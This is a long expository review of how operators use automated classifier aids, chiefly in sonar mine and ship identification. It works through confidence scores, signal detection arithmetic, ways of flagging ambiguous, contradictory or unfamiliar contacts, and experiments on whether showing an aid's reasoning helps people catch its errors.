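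The strategy is sometimes reasonable. In this example, it is better than accepting every label if accepting a wrong label is more than 1.35 times (23/17) as bad as rejecting a correct one. The ratio could easily be higher for a pilot who might be wrong about ice, or for a ship entering a minefield.

A low score is more useful as a prompt to check. Suppose the operator accepts the 60 high-confidence labels and examines the other 40 as well as operator B does, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The number of right decisions rises to 89, with fewer than half of the contacts examined. But if the classifier is unsure because the image is murky, the operator may not be able to judge it any better. An operator who guessed on those 40 contacts would average only 77 right decisions overall, fewer than by accepting every label. For the check to help, the operator needs a clearer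 image, another sensor or some knowledge of the area.

Tatasciore and colleagues' participants also rejected more of the less confident advice, whether it was right or wrong, and became no better at telling the two apart. Graded alarms have had better results. Wiczorek and Manzey compared alarms that distinguish only "ok" from "too high" with alarms that add a middle level, "potentially too high". Tatasciore and colleagues describe the results as positive and suggest that the extra level helped people estimate how likely a critical event was. People who rely on an alarm are often busy with another task and not watching the raw reading, so the level gives them new information. The middle level also suggests a sensible response, which is to check the reading before acting.

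### How much a score can add

In other experiments, people had already seen what the aid was judging. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked participants whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. The aid was right 93% of the time. Adding a number for the strength of its evidence to its plain answer did not improve people's use of the aid. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis covering three experiments with a 93% reliable aid, reports that the aid improved people's decisions, but that those decisions fell far short of what ideally combining the person's and the aid's judgments would have achieved.

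Signal detection theory gives a formula for the ideal combination. If a person and an aid make unrelated errors and both provide graded evidence, their best joint sensitivity is

joint d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²)

An unbiased aid that is right 93% of the time has a d′ of about 2.95. Working alone, a person with a d′ of 1.5 would be right about 77% of the time. The table shows how often the two could be right together if the person used the aid perfectly.

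| | Aid right 75% of the time | Aid right 93% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers from the aid | 82.5% | 93.5% |
| Answers with graded confidence | 84.3% | 95.1% |

Even when a person uses it perfectly, graded confidence adds less than two percentage points. The gain is small because the person can already overrule an answer that comes without a score when their own evidence is strong. It would be smaller still if the person and the aid had trouble with the same images, as they probably would when both are looking at the same unclear sonar picture. It is therefore unsurprising that some experiments find no benefit in such tasks, and these results do not show that people ignore the score. An experimenter would need many trials to detect an improvement of a point or two, especially since real people use aids much less efficiently than the formula assumes.

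The same reasoning may explain a null result in simulated ship navigation. In *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022), participants steered a simple simulated ship with a highly reliable but imperfect collision-avoidance aid. The aid sometimes showed its confidence, which the researchers tied to the actual difficulty of the situation. People who followed the advice passed other ships at safer distances, but showing the confidence did not make participants follow it more often or steer more safely. If they could already see that an encounter was difficult, a low score would have added little information. Overall compliance could also miss an effect, because a good confidence display should make people follow some advice more and other advice less, and these changes could cancel out. The lack of any gain in safety is stronger evidence that the display did not help.

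### Telling operators how often the aid is wrong

A navy can also tell operators about the aid's record instead of its confidence in each label. Knocton and colleagues review earlier research which found that people tend to rely on an aid more appropriately when they know its reliability, and may form unrealistic expectations when they don't. Knocton and colleagues asked whether disclosing the kind of errors an aid makes also helps.

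In one study, 70 people from a university community, none of them trained sonar operators, looked for mines that software had inserted into half of the sonar images. An automated aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of images, but the researchers changed the balance between its misses and false alarms from the first block of 100 images to the second.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
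|---|---|---|
| Images without a mine that got a box | 12% | 24% |
| Mines that the aid missed | 22% | 10% |
| Effect of a box on the odds of a mine | × 6.5 | × 3.75 |
| Effect of no box on the odds of a mine | × 0.25 | × 0.13 |

The last two rows are likelihood ratios calculated from the error rates. They show how an ideal user would adapt. When the aid gives more false alarms, a box deserves less weight, but an image without a box is more likely to be safe.

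One group learned the false alarm rate before each block and the other did not. The results matched those Knocton reported in 2020. When there were more false alarms, the uninformed group's response bias shifted by 0.11 towards reporting a mine. The informed group's bias shifted by 0.03, which could have been chance. The informed group had greater trust but was not significantly better at finding mines.

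The aid did not improve accuracy with either setting. Participants were right on 84% of images in their second block without it, 81% with the first setting and 82% with the second. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with the second setting than without the aid. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone could reach about 90% by making ideal use of this aid, if their errors were unrelated to the aid's. Knocton and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the boxes instead of examining the images properly.

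A false alarm rate is the same for every box in a block, so it cannot show which boxes are wrong. This would explain why the disclosure did not raise sensitivity. The instructions also gave the false alarm rate as a number but said only that the aid might detect "more" or "fewer" mines, so participants could not have worked out how much to rely on a box.

Knocton and colleagues propose that future experiments tell people what share of the boxes contain a mine. This figure would be easier to use, but it would go out of date whenever the survey area changed. The shares in their experiment were 87% and 79%. If only one image in a hundred contained a mine, the same error rates would give shares of about 6% and 4%.

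### Numbers, words and colours

Most of these experiments changed what people knew about the aid as well as how the screen presented it. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tested whether the format of the aid's advice mattered in another task with blue and orange dots. The formats included percentages and likelihood ratios such as 39:1, and none of them made people use the aid better. With two equally common classes, 39:1 and 97.5% mean the same thing, so a large difference would have been surprising. They would not be interchangeable on a sonar display, because a likelihood ratio leaves out how common mines are in the area and a percentage should include it.

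Words take less effort to interpret than numbers, but as Tatasciore and colleagues note, people may not know where the boundaries between categories lie. One operator might take "somewhat confident" to mean 60% and another 80%. Operators can learn what each word means through training or from a percentage printed beside it, but either one has to be updated when the base rate changes.

Graphics can show confidence at each place in an image, which words and numbers cannot. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) compared two ways of marking what a classifier has found. Hard highlighting draws a box around every place that scores above a threshold. Soft highlighting shades the whole image by score, so the highest-scoring places stand out most.

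In their first experiments, online participants searched grids of handwritten digits for the digit 2, with shading from simulated classifiers. Even a weak classifier with a d′ of 0.75 seemed to help. Halfway through the 15 seconds allowed, people had found 54% of the targets with its shading and 49% without it. Kneusel and Mozer warn that they tried several comparisons before finding this difference. A later experiment with 41 people gave a clearer result, in which soft highlighting beat hard highlighting with classifiers of the same quality.

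They then trained a neural network to find McDonald's restaurants in black-and-white satellite photographs. With hard highlighting, each photograph had 2 to 15 red boxes. With soft highlighting, areas more likely to contain a restaurant were a deeper red, but each pixel kept its original lightness, so the detail underneath stayed visible. The next table covers two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, a buzzer sounded after every wrong click and people could keep searching. In the second, they gave one answer per photograph and learned afterwards whether it was right.

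| | No highlighting | Boxes | Graded colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with buzzer | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Time to decide there was no restaurant, with buzzer | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Restaurants found, one answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (d′), one answer | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

The classifier alone had a d′ of about 2.0 or 2.2, depending on its threshold, so people with either type of highlighting did better than people or the classifier alone. Both types also led people to report more restaurants that were not there. People clearly found a larger share of the restaurants with colour than with boxes, but the difference in sensitivity could have arisen by chance (p = 0.057 when Kneusel and Mozer calculated sensitivity for each person).

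This is a much larger benefit than the two points that graded confidence could add in the dots task. The searchers could not take in a whole photograph at once, so the colour showed them where to look, and they could check each place by looking at it. Boxes also guide the search, but they give every marked place the same priority and don't show places just under the threshold. In the experiment with the buzzer, restaurants that had scored below 0.5 had no box, and people found more of them with colour than with boxes. Kneusel and Mozer cite medical research in which a mark in the wrong place led people to miss twice as many targets as no mark did.

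These participants were novices, and trained analysts may gain less. Their task was to find objects, which comes before deciding whether to accept or reject a label. Colour could help a sonar operator scan a long strip of seabed for contacts that the software scored too low to flag. But when the operator is examining a single flagged contact, colouring it by its overall score would only repeat the number already on the screen.

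## Telling ambiguous, contradictory and abnormal contacts apart

Contacts with the same score can need different responses from the operator, even if the score is well calibrated. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, mine and rock, and gives each of three contacts a score of 0.60 for "mine".

The ambiguous contact is a half-buried lump in an area where mines and rocks are equally common. A mine is 1.8 times as likely as a rock to produce its faint echo, and 0.83 times as likely to produce its blurred outline. Together, these give odds of about 1.5:1 that the contact is a mine, or a probability of 0.60.

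The contradictory contact is the one with the irregular shadow from the earlier example. Its area has one mine for every four rocks, so the odds that it is a mine start at 1:4. The two features found multiply those odds by 48, and the missing straight edge multiplies them by 0.125, which also gives 1.5:1.

The abnormal contact is a lost shipping container, which is neither a mine nor a rock. Mines and rocks are equally common here, and only 0.03% of mines and 0.02% of rocks would produce its readings, so the likelihood ratio of mine to rock is again 1.5.

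A score of 0.60 is low enough to prompt a second look. But if the probability of the container's readings were 0.0001 for a mine and 0.000001 for a rock, the ratio would be 100 and the score 0.99, even though the container would fit the mine class even less well than before. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the classes on the list, so a class that fits the readings very poorly can still score high if the others fit even worse.

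| | Ambiguous | Contradictory | Abnormal | Abnormal, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "mine" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Margin over "rock" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Entropy (maximum 0.69) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Effect of the evidence on the odds | × 1.8 and × 0.83 | × 48 and × 0.125 | × 1.5 overall | × 100 overall |
| Overall probability of the readings | 0.19 | 0.024 | 0.00025 | 0.00005 |

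The last row shows the probability of the readings averaged over mines and rocks, weighted by how common each is. The assumed probabilities of the ambiguous contact's readings are 0.225 if it is a mine and 0.15 if it is a rock. For the contradictory contact, they are 0.072 and 0.012.

The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. A small margin or high entropy is the usual sign of ambiguity, but both depend only on the scores, so they are the same for all three contacts that score 0.60 and don't flag the one that scores 0.99. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a neural network's entropy can be high both for ambiguous examples of known classes and for unfamiliar objects.

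### Weak evidence and evidence that fits both classes

An evidence display would show most rows for an ambiguous contact as weak or "not assessed", and a line above them could read "Evidence too weak to decide". The sensible next step is usually to look again from closer or from another angle.

Another look at a contact may not help if the possible classes share the features it would show. *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (2024) distinguishes vacuity, a lack of evidence, from vagueness, evidence that fits several classes equally well. If a boulder and a mine both give a hard echo and measure 2 metres, a sharper image will only confirm that the contact could be either. The operator needs a feature that differs between them, such as a magnetic signature.

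With more than two classes, margin and entropy can rank contacts differently by ambiguity. A contact with scores of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 is more ambiguous by margin (0.01 against 0.17), but one with scores of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 is more ambiguous by entropy (1.07 against 0.96). Margin is more useful for choosing a test to separate the two leading classes, and entropy for showing that several classes remain possible.

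### Finding and resolving a contradiction

Like Horizon, some classifiers separate conflict from ignorance. They do this by returning an amount of evidence for each class. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) gives an example with two classes, where 50 for each indicates conflict and 1 for each indicates ignorance.

For a list of features, a simple measure of conflict is the total weight of evidence on the weaker side. In the units used earlier, where +1 doubles the odds, the contradictory contact has a weight of 5.6 for a mine and 3 against, so its conflict is 3. The ambiguous contact's conflict is about 0.3. A display could flag every contact with a weight of at least 2 on each side, enough to multiply or divide the odds by four.

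*Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (2013), which concerns software for Bayesian networks, proposes a measure that compares the findings with one another:

conflict = log [(P(x) × … × P(y)) / P(x, …, y)]

The numerator is how often the findings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often they would occur together under the model. Features of the same class tend to occur together, which makes the result negative. A positive result means the combination is rarer than it would be by chance.

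Suppose that 90% of mines and 15% of rocks have one of the two features found on the contradictory contact, and that 80% of mines and 10% of rocks have the other. In an area with one mine for every four rocks, the overall probabilities of these two features and of a shadow without a straight edge are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.66. If the three were unrelated, 4.8% of contacts would have this combination, but the model's figure is only 2.4%. Using base-2 logarithms, the conflict is about +1, whereas with a straight-edged shadow it would have been −2.4. According to the HUGIN paper, the significance of particular positive values needs more work, so a designer would have to choose the threshold by testing it on identified contacts.

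Software can find which row is responsible by removing each finding in turn and recalculating the probability. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020) describes this method for medical decisions. All the evidence together raises the probability of a mine from 0.20 to 0.60. Without the missing-edge finding the probability would be 0.92, so that row lowers it, against the overall increase. The feature whose ratio is 8 contributes to the increase, because the probability would be 0.16 without it.

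*A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013) treats high conflict as a signal to re-examine the model, starting with the arguments that, if weakened, would reduce the conflict most. The display could say "Strong evidence both ways: size fits a mine, shadow does not." The operator would check whether the software had measured the right shadow, then send the vehicle for a pass at right angles. Measuring the length again would be less useful, because nobody doubts it. The operator should not discount the shadow just because it conflicts with the other rows, since the contact may be a rock the size of a mine.

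### A sensor report that is implausible for its location

A contact's features can agree with one another and still conflict with its location. In *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, George, Banerjee and Moore (2018) imagine a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. An operator could accept both reports, reject the New York one as too surprising, or correct the figures by hand, perhaps to 90% for Kiev and 0.01% for New York.

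The hand correction implies a base rate. If the sensor's 80% assumes even odds, its report multiplies the odds of bombers by 4. A final figure of 0.01% for New York therefore means the operator put the odds at about 1 to 40,000 before the report. That number is easier to question than an unexplained correction.

George and colleagues' software adjusts a sensor's probabilities by learning which objects tend to appear together, which helps only if the software has the right context. In one test, a photograph contained a clear dog and a blurred object that the sensor rated as equally likely to be a dog, a cat or a pair of skis. Using patterns from more than 82,000 photographs, the software lowered the probability of skis from 33% to 22%. The probability was 0.65% when the photograph was identified as part of an animal collection and 64% when it was identified as part of a sports collection.

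The model changes a sensor's reading little when the sensor reports high certainty. George and colleagues compare this to a person who says "I know a tiger when I see one!" This is risky when a sensor can report high certainty and still be wrong. If the prior odds of bombers over New York were 1 to 40,000, even a report that multiplied those odds by 99 would raise the probability only to about 0.25%. A sensor may also report high certainty because it compared two classes that both fit badly.

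However, a navy needs to notice an attack where nobody expects one, so a low base rate should not remove the report from the screen. The display could show "Sensor: bomber, 0.80" beside "Location: bombers extremely rare here". The operator should then check a source that does not depend on the same sensor, such as a flight plan or another radar. The officer in the carrier story used the ship's operating area as this kind of check when the software's label made no sense.

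### When no known class fits

The overall probability of the readings can reveal an abnormal contact, but only if the software compares it with what identified mines and rocks usually get for the same measurements, or with a rival explanation. A fixed cutoff would flag every contact with a long list of features. For an ordinary mine with twelve independent features, each present half the time, any particular combination of them has a probability of about 0.00024, which is as low as the shipping container's figure.

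*A Study of Scaling Issues in Bayesian Belief Networks for Ship Classification* (Musman and Chang, 2013) describes a prototype from the early 1990s that compared about 15 features of a ship with stored descriptions of more than 200 types. The prototype also had an alternative hypothesis, "Other", under which every size of error was equally likely. For each type, it calculated how well the description explained the observations compared with "Other". If "Other" explained them better than every known type did, the conclusion could be "Target is something else."

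The same idea corrects the score of 0.99. Suppose the sonar takes two measurements and sorts each into ten bands, and each of the 100 combinations has a probability of 0.01 under "Other". If 10% of contacts are "Other" and the rest are split equally between mines and rocks, the score for "mine" falls from 0.99 to 0.04 and "Other" gets 0.96. The container that scored 0.60 gets 0.82 for "Other". The ambiguous lump gets less than 0.01, so its label hardly changes. When "Other" scores highest, a display could show "Unknown object: closest match mine, poor fit". The operator should treat that contact as unidentified and get another kind of evidence, such as a camera image, before choosing any class.

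Musman and Chang's prototype once scored one ship type clearly above the other known types, but its lead over "Other" was too small for such a good image. They inspected the data and found that the type was right but that someone had removed one of the ship's masts. A list of scores for known types alone would have hidden this modification. This is a single anecdote, and Musman and Chang had not been able to analyse the prototype's performance in detail.

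The mast example also shows why comparing the best match with "Other" may not be enough. Suppose 14 of a ship's features are each twice as probable under the known type as under "Other", but the missing mast is only a tenth as probable. The known type is still favored by a factor of about 1,600. The mismatch shows up only when this factor is compared with the 33,000 or so that a complete match would give. A blurred image would not be expected to give so strong a match, so the missing mast might go unnoticed.

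Features that every class shares can also hide an unfamiliar object. Musman and Chang note that all ships have a superstructure and masts, and that the types differ in the details. If ten of the 15 features were common to all ships, an unfamiliar ship would match a known type on those ten. Even if it failed on the other five, with a ratio of 0.3 each, the known type would still fit about 2.5 times better than "Other". The display should therefore separate "is a ship" from "is this type of ship", and base the second judgment on the details that differ between types.

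### Novelty scores in radar and sonar recognition

Neural network classifiers do not normally calculate how probable an image is given each class. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) explains that softmax scores can represent overlapping classes but may stay high for inputs far from the training data. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of finding inputs unlike the training data.

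One method treats the numbers in a network's last internal layer as a position. The software averages the positions of the training images in each class to find the class centres, then calculates:

novelty score = distance from the contact to the nearest class centre

A contact far from every centre is unfamiliar, while one close to two centres is ambiguous. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) used satellite radar images of cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers. They left one type at a time out of the training data and checked whether the score picked it out. Each figure in the table is the chance that a ship of the missing type gets a higher novelty score than a ship of a known type, so 50% is no better than guessing. The softmax score counts low confidence as novelty.

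| Type missing from training | Softmax, fine images | Distance, fine images | Softmax, coarse images | Distance, coarse images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | 63% | 60% | 46% | 58% |
| Fishing | 42% | 66% | 75% | 83% |
| Tanker | 43% | 88% | 58% | 48% |

The fine images have a resolution of about 1.5 metres and the coarse ones about 20 metres. Distance did better in four of the six tests, but it could not find tankers in the coarse images. Awais and colleagues suggest that distance fails when an unfamiliar type lies close to the known ones. Softmax figures below 50% mean the classifier tended to be more confident about unfamiliar ships than familiar ones. Each figure comes from the best of six networks, but a navy could not pick the best network for ships it had never seen.

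Distance was also only about as good as guessing for detecting wrong labels among ships of known types, scoring between 42% and 57%. A contact can be near a class centre and still have the wrong label, so a display needs separate measures of novelty and ambiguity.

Unfamiliar objects closely related to known classes are hard to detect in ordinary photographs too. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) reports that softmax confidence had a false positive rate of 64% when set to detect 95% of unfamiliar aircraft closely related to the known ones. The average was 18% for telling cars from unrelated pictures, although the two tests used different data. If one contact in 100 were unfamiliar, an alarm with a 64% false positive rate would flag about 643 of every 1,000 contacts, fewer than ten of them correctly, and operators would soon ignore it.

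How hard it is to recognize an unknown class can depend on which classes the classifier was trained on. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five of ten vehicle types in radar images. A threshold on the network's top softmax score separated the other five types from these fairly well. When they swapped the two groups, the scores of known and unknown vehicles overlapped much more. Testing only the first split would have made the threshold seem more reliable than it was.

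A classifier can label an image correctly even when the image has a high novelty score. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types with heavy noise added (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025). They flagged a new image if it was farther from its nearest training image than 99% of the training images were from theirs. On simulated images of the same vehicle types without the noise, four networks flagged 48% to 92% of the images but labelled 91% to 99% of all the images correctly.

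Rainey and colleagues conclude that novelty is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Their results on real radar images are a little more encouraging, since labels on images flagged as novel were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate than labels on the rest. But with the most accurate of the four networks, rejecting every flagged label would discard 336 correct labels along with 96 wrong ones, so a flag is a better reason to examine a contact than to reject its label.

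Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such errors are built into the methods, because being uncertain or far from the training data is not the same as belonging to an unknown class. They find that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch.

Adding an "unknown" option also makes a classifier less accurate on familiar contacts. *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025) describes a radio-signal experiment in which a classifier without this option identified 94.5% of known signals. A classifier with the option identified 86% of known signals and detected 95.5% of unknown ones. If all errors are equally bad, the option gives more correct answers overall once unknown signals exceed about 8% of the total.

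In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, Tyagi (2026) tested a passive sonar system that compares the noise a contact makes with recordings of individual ships and can label the contact "unknown" if none is similar enough. With 40 ships in the collection, the closest recording came from the right ship only 25% of the time. Tyagi recommends using the ranked list of matches to help analysts sort contacts, not to identify ships. Some recordings of the same passage were listed under different names, which made the results look 16 to 21 points better until Tyagi merged them. The same mistake could make a novelty detector look good, since familiar ships would seem more familiar in testing than on another day.

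As *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out, detection software may also ignore an unknown object altogether, in which case no novelty score will reveal it.

### One "uncertain" category is too few

Many systems have a single middle category for doubtful contacts. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, asked 35 people, most of them students, to sort simulated contacts without help from AI. Participants counted how many of a contact's seven features looked suspicious. Up to two meant "friendly", three or four meant "uncertain", and five or more meant "suspect". After training, they had to apply this rule from memory. Each 12-minute scenario had 30 contacts whose features changed twice.

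Schulze and colleagues report that participants classified contacts correctly about 81% of the time. They most often misclassified "uncertain" contacts and rarely confused friendly contacts with suspect ones. When they erred, they tended to choose the less threatening category. Some concentration of errors in the uncertain category is to be expected, because it lies between the other two and can be confused with either. As a share of each category, errors were more common for suspect contacts than for uncertain ones in three of the four scenarios, including training. Participants recognised 60% to 75% of suspect contacts and 71% to 83% of uncertain ones.

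These errors show that people can struggle to keep a middle category up to date even when the rule is simple. They do not show how well people judge weak or conflicting evidence, because the rule gave every contact a correct category. The rule also gives every feature equal weight, so a vessel with three faintly suspicious features would be "uncertain", as would one with three strong signs of hostility and four strong signs of innocence, although only the second is contradictory. A vessel unlike anything on the list could end up in any of the three categories.

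An evidence display could replace "uncertain" with the reason for the doubt. The software should first check whether the contact fits any known class, because the score means little if it fits none. It should then look for strong conflicting evidence, including evidence from the location, and call the contact ambiguous only if a known class fits and there is no such conflict. Some contacts will have more than one problem. A damaged mine may look both contradictory and abnormal, and the display should show both warnings, since a check of the shadow alone might not reveal the damage.

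## Does showing the evidence help operators catch errors?

In most of the experiments below, people who could see more of an automated aid's reasoning accepted more of its correct advice but rejected about the same share of its wrong advice. Overall accuracy usually rose, because most of the advice was correct.

Several of the experiments involve choosing vehicles or steering ships, but participants still had to accept or reject a machine's answer. Hits, correct rejections and d′ therefore mean the same as they do for sonar labels.

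### An aid that was wrong a quarter of the time

Tatasciore and colleagues tested evidence and confidence together. They gave 200 missions to each of 131 undergraduates, whose average age was 20. In each mission, the student chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, based on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. Each mission gave these quantities different weights, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Conditions along the route, such as rain, could raise or lower the quantities.

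A program called the Recommender recommended one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B. Students had 25 seconds to choose, and after each mission they learned whether their choice and the program's advice had been right. Plan A was wrong on 25% of missions because the program had left out a condition on the route, miscalculated its effect, or both. On 10% of the missions with correct advice, the program made similar mistakes that did not change the answer, so students could not safely reject the advice whenever they found a mistake.

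Students used a low-transparency display for half of the missions and a high-transparency display for the other half. The low-transparency display showed only how heavily the program weighted each quantity. The high-transparency display also marked the better vehicle on each quantity and showed the program's calculation as bar graphs, with a symbol for each condition counted and the amount added or subtracted. About half of the students also saw the program's confidence.

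| | Low transparency, no confidence | High transparency, no confidence | Low transparency, with confidence | High transparency, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hits) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
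| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |

The figures above match the paper's text and detailed results, but a summary table appears to swap the hit rates for the two displays.

Each block of 100 missions contained 75 correct recommendations and 25 wrong ones. With the fuller display, students accepted about four more of the correct recommendations but rejected, on average, only 0.25 more of the wrong ones. The experiment is unlikely to have missed a large improvement in correct rejections, because the margin of error on that change, judging by how much the students varied, is probably no more than five percentage points.

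Tatasciore and colleagues report that students' bias towards agreeing with advice grew with transparency. It grew because the students accepted more of the correct advice. They accepted 27% or 28% of the wrong plans with either display, so they did not show the over-reliance on wrong advice that Tatasciore and colleagues warn transparency may cause.

If accepting a wrong plan is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the stronger bias toward accepting plans was an improvement. With three correct plans for every wrong one and a d′ of about 2.15, the best value of c is −0.51. The students averaged about −0.40, so they were still slightly too ready to reject. If accepting a wrong plan were three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best value would be 0, and the stronger bias would make their decisions worse.

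The students first practised on 20 missions without the program and were right about 83% of the time. They were again right about 83% of the time with the low-transparency display, and about 87% with the high-transparency display. Practice missions are a poor baseline because people are still learning, but the comparison suggests that the program did little to help students who could not see its calculation.

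The graphs did not label missing evidence. When the program overlooked rain on the route, the graph had no rain symbol. Conditions off the route had no symbol either, so an empty space above a bar was usually normal. To find the mistake, a student had to compare the graph with the map or with a list of alerts, both of which included every condition.

A row that read "rain on route: not included" would have shown the mistake directly. The program could not have produced this row from its own calculation, because the calculation did not include the rain. Separate software could have produced it by comparing the calculation with the list of alerts, just as a class template would be used to check a sonar contact.

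### Confidence alongside the evidence

The 67 students who saw the program's confidence learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. These figures were accurate. In each block, the program was right on 45 of the 50 missions where it was highly confident, and on 30 of the other 50, where it was somewhat confident.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
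|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 0.87 of 30 | 0.91 of 45 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0.74 of 20 | 0.64 of 5 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

Students clearly used the confidence level, and it changed which wrong plans they rejected, but it barely changed the total. Students who saw it rejected 74% of one group of 20 wrong plans and 64% of the other 5, which comes to 18 of 25, or 72%. Students who saw no confidence level rejected almost exactly the same share.

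As in the dots task, even perfect use of the two levels would have added little. A person with a d′ of 2 would have made about 1.5 more correct decisions in every 100.

Tatasciore and colleagues expected students to check the evidence when the program's confidence was low, so that the fuller display would help most on those missions. They found no such effect. When the program gave wrong advice with high confidence, students rejected it 62% of the time with the low-transparency display and 67% with the fuller one. Each block had only five of these missions, and the difference could easily be chance.

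### Identifying ships with an aid that lacked some of the data

Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, obtained a similar result in a task much closer to contact classification. The participants were 27 civilian staff at an Australian defence laboratory who had little or no experience of identifying ships. They labelled radar contacts as friendly, neutral or suspect. An automated aid recommended an identity based on data from an uncrewed aircraft.

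The basic display had a coloured light for each of three attributes: the ship's appearance, its speed and course, and its electronic emissions. Green meant no threat, red meant a possible threat and yellow meant no information was available. A second display added written reasons, and a third added the reasons and a projection of what might happen next. Participants used each display for 20 scored contacts, and the aid was wrong about six of them. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Chan reports.

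| | Lights only | Lights and reasons | Lights, reasons and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, of 378 | 317 (84%) | 354 (94%) | 369 (98%) |
| Wrong advice rejected and right identity chosen, of 162 | 134 (83%) | 123 (76%) | 132 (81%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| Time to accept correct advice | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
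| Time to reject wrong advice | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |

Participants accepted more of the correct recommendations with each addition to the display, but the share of wrong recommendations they rejected did not change significantly. With only six wrong recommendations per display and 27 participants, the margin of error on that change is about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain or loss. Ratings of overall workload did not change, but participants took about seven seconds longer to reject wrong recommendations when the display included reasons.

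The design helps explain why the reasons did not lead to more rejections. The aid was wrong only when it lacked information from the ship's own radar or the identification signals that ships broadcast. Its written reasons were accurate but incomplete, so someone who read them carefully would find no mistake in them. The evidence against the label was elsewhere on the screen. The officer in the carrier story was in much the same position, since the software lacked the ship's location and other intelligence.

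As with the students, greater agreement was not necessarily a fault. There were 14 correct recommendations for every six wrong ones. At that ratio, if both kinds of error are equally serious, the best value of c with the lights alone is −0.43. The participants' value was −0.01, so they were rejecting too many recommendations. The reasons and projection in the fullest display brought them to −0.34, almost exactly the best value for that display, −0.32.

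The yellow light is the closest equivalent to a "not assessed" label in these experiments. All three displays had it, so Chan's results cannot show whether it helped.

However, Chan cites four earlier studies in which people made better decisions about wrong advice as well as correct advice. One of them, by Helldin in 2014, tested defence personnel on automated target classification. They did better when they saw the reasons behind the proposed class, but they also took longer and reported a higher workload. The display with reasons contained far more information than the others, and participants said that more training would have helped them decide better and faster.

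### When the aid is usually right

People may stop checking an aid that has nearly always been right, even when they can see the evidence. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, with 193 people and a similar vehicle task. The aid was correct on 65% of 120 missions for some participants and on 90% for others. The display showed either the aid's final scores alone or the scores and the calculation behind them.

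Participants also had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate, and accepting correct advice counted as a hit only if that judgment was right too. Gegoff and colleagues take a hit as proof that people understood why they were accepting the advice. But a high hit rate is weaker evidence of understanding than they suggest, because someone who marked everything as accurate and always accepted the advice would have scored a hit on every mission where the aid made no mistake.

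The hit rate rose from 0.88 to 0.94 when people could see the calculation. Most of the benefit went to those with the less reliable aid, who otherwise rejected too much good advice. The average time for a correct decision fell from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, and workload fell slightly.

The rate of correct rejections did not improve overall. Among people who saw the calculation, it was 0.76 with the less reliable aid and 0.65 with the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the evidence less closely when the aid was usually right. The evidence for the drop in correct rejections is fairly weak. The test of whether the effect of reliability differed between displays was not significant (p = 0.12), and people with the more reliable aid had at most 12 wrong plans to reject in the whole experiment.

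Operators with a lower correct rejection rate can still let fewer errors through if their classifier makes fewer errors. Suppose one classifier mislabels 35 of every 100 contacts and its operator rejects 76% of those wrong labels. The operator would accept an average of 8.4 wrong labels per 100 contacts. If another classifier mislabels only 10 of every 100 and its operator rejects 65% of those, the operator would accept an average of 3.5.

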